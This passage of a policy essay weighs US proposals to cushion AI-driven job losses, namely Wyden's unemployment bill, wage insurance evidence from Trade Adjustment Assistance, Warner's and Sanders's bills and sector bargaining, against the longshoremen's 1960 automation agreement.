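Unemployment insurance already has pooled funding and a fairly simple condition for payment. The Economic Policy Institute describes it as a reserve that builds up tax money in stable periods to pay out later. Claimants must have lost a job, but they usually don't have to show that automation was the cause.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and three other Democrats released a draft bill to extend unemployment benefits in October 2026. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by 2028. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. People who lost their jobs to technological change could also receive up to 26 more weeks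 of support while they retrained.

The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) also describes a separate "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside the ordinary system, including gig workers. Wyden has also proposed an excise tax on data-centre operators to help fund support for workers. The announcement gives no total cost. Blake thought the bill was unlikely to get through a Senate committee that Republicans controlled.

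A trigger based on the unemployment rate is hard to manipulate and costs little if mass unemployment never arrives, but it could miss the collapse of a single occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representative jobs in 2024, in a national labour force of roughly 170 million. If everyone in those jobs became unemployed at once and nothing else changed, the national rate would rise by about 1.6 percentage points, from November's 4.0 per cent to 5.6 per cent. The representatives could still claim ordinary benefits, but the rate would remain far below the level that allows 52 weeks.

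The retraining payments would reach them sooner, but they bring back the question of cause, because they are for people whom technology has displaced.

The draft also has a section on short-time compensation, an existing form of unemployment insurance for workers whose employer cuts hours instead of laying people off. Suppose a worker earns $1,200 a week and would get $600 if unemployed. If her employer cuts her week by a fifth, she earns $960 and receives a fifth of the benefit, $120, for a total of $1,080. This is similar to the longshoremen's Pay Guarantee Plan, which topped up the pay of men who were short of work. Short-time compensation suits a temporary fall in work better than a permanent one, since somebody has to keep paying for the missing hours.

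In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) argues that sweeping job losses would require policies beyond unemployment insurance. Someone whose occupation had mostly disappeared would exhaust even 52 weeks of benefits and might have to start again at much lower pay.

### Wage insurance and the evidence from trade

Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job that pays less. TAA has included it since 2002 for people aged 50 and over, and pays up to half the gap for up to two years. Someone who earned $45,000 and now earns $36,000 could receive $4,500 a year, or $9,000 in all. Wage insurance starts when a person finds full-time work, which is when unemployment benefit usually stops, so it encourages people to accept a job sooner.

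*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that wage insurance could lead workers to accept jobs that suit them less well, with pay that stays low after the benefit expires.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested this by linking TAA petitions to census records of workers and their employers. They compared workers who were slightly over 50 when they lost their jobs with workers who were slightly under. These two groups should be much alike apart from their eligibility. Comparing people who claimed wage insurance with those who did not would be misleading, because people who choose to claim may differ from those who do not. As they explain in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog, both age groups could get TAA's training and extended unemployment benefits.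 The study therefore measures what wage insurance adds to other help, and cannot show how well it would work alone.

Hyman and colleagues found that eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. This is good evidence against the fear that workers would end up in permanently worse jobs, at least for this group. They also concluded that the programme pays for itself, even under conservative assumptions. This is plausible, since people who return to work earlier receive less in benefits and pay more tax.

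The earlier *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used state records from Virginia. It also found more employment in the short run, and suggested that wage insurance and TAA training might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance has an advantage for people who cannot spend months in a classroom. The comparison does not establish that either would work well for people who lose jobs to AI.

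These workers lost their jobs to trade while many other employers were still hiring people with their skills. AI could reduce demand for a skill across a whole country, and displaced workers may then find no new job with a wage for the insurance to top up. The results also come from people close to 50. So far, young workers have fallen furthest behind in jobs exposed to AI, and a graduate who never got a first job has no former wage to insure.

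### Who controls the money

Trustees from the union and the employers ran the 1960 fund, so neither side could change the benefits alone. The public proposals give workers less control. Warner's bill would create a national board that could only advise. The labour secretary would lead the board and appoint members to it, a third from business, a third from labour and a third from government and education. The bill's fund could spend only what Congress allowed in its regular spending laws. Kelly's proposed council would include experts from labour, higher education and workforce development.

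In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed a much larger public role. His bill would take a one-time tax, paid in shares, from AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, giving the government half of each company. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the fund's solvency.

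Those duties could conflict. A fund that owns half of today's leading AI companies loses money if a newcomer takes their customers, so its commissioners would have a financial reason to protect those companies from competition. The duty to promote fair competition only partly addresses this, because it depends on commissioners being willing to lower the value of their own fund.

Warner's bill could also favour established companies by offering grants to employers that keep or retrain staff. Some employers would take the money for people they intended to keep anyway. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring each employer to set targets, consult affected workers and return the money if it breaks the agreement. Officials would still have to judge what the employer would have done without a grant.

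### Bargaining for a whole industry

Sector-wide bargaining, which the Center for American Progress recommends, would give workers more control over these decisions. Representatives of workers and employers would negotiate terms for an entire industry, including companies without a union. A sector agreement could require every insurer to contribute to the same fund, so that no company gained an advantage by refusing. It could also apply a trigger based on hours and output to the whole industry, including any AI-based competitor.

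It would work less well where the competitor belongs to another industry. If insurers buy automated claims handling from a software company, that company may be outside the agreement even though its product replaces insurance clerks. Someone would also have to choose representatives for workers who mostly belong to no union.

A law can make employers attend negotiations, but it cannot give workers the leverage longshoremen had because shipping lines needed them. If the talks fail, arbitrators could impose terms, though they may be cautious. In Ontario, for example, a board refused an AI clause that hospital workers wanted. The Economic Policy Institute also wants Congress to strengthen ordinary bargaining through the PRO Act, a bill to protect union organising. More union members would strengthen the workers' side in industry talks, but organising them would take time.

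### Whether AI losses deserve special treatment

Suppose two clerks of the same age and pay lose their jobs, one because of AI and the other because her employer went bankrupt. They have the same bills to pay, and it is hard to explain why only the first should get extra money. So the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends reducing the harm from job loss, whatever the cause.

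A company that replaces a clerk with AI to save money gains from the clerk's loss and can afford to share the gain, whereas nobody profits in the same way when a clerk loses a job to bankruptcy. But this difference is a better argument for making those who profit from AI pay than for limiting compensation to the workers it replaces. Congress could tax AI companies and use the revenue to support everyone who loses a job, which would also avoid most disputes over whether AI caused a particular job loss.

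Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, goes further and would also pay people who have lost nothing. Its rationale is that AI gets its value from humanity's books, code, art and conversations, and that "the public should share in that wealth". This is a claim, on behalf of the whole population, to what the longshoremen called a share of the machine.

Spread that widely, the money might not replace much of a worker's lost pay. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. For a $1 trillion fund, that would be $50 billion, or about $150 for each US resident if all of it went on direct payments. A clerk who had lost a $60,000 job would receive the same $150 as an engineer whose pay had doubled. Even a $10 trillion fund would pay the clerk only about $1,500 a year, so she would still need unemployment insurance.

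Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now, though some critics would prefer to wait until the losses are clearer. An automatic trigger makes waiting harder to justify, because Congress can pass the law early and most of the cost arises only if people lose their jobs.

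### The missing vote

The longshoremen's employers had to agree among themselves before they could pool funds. A government could probably pool them more easily, because a company cannot opt out of a tax. Governments also already hold the wage and unemployment records needed for a simple trigger.

But none of the bills would let workers vote on whether their employer may install an AI system, whereas the longshoremen could have rejected the 1960 agreement and kept their work rules. A public scheme compensates workers after someone else has made the decision. Warner's bill comes closest to giving them a say, since employers that want a grant must consult the workers it covers, but an employer can decline the grant and install the system anyway.

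Workers also have less power to keep a public benefit than one their union negotiated. Congress let TAA's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022, and Warner's fund would end after five years unless Congress renewed it. The longshoremen's compensation also had an expiry date, but they could strike and close the ports when their contract ran out in 1971. People who have lost their jobs to AI can vote, but so can millions of others who may be benefiting from cheaper services.

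The longshoremen's vote left out B men, casuals and everyone who applied later. A public scheme could pay people like them regardless of union membership.
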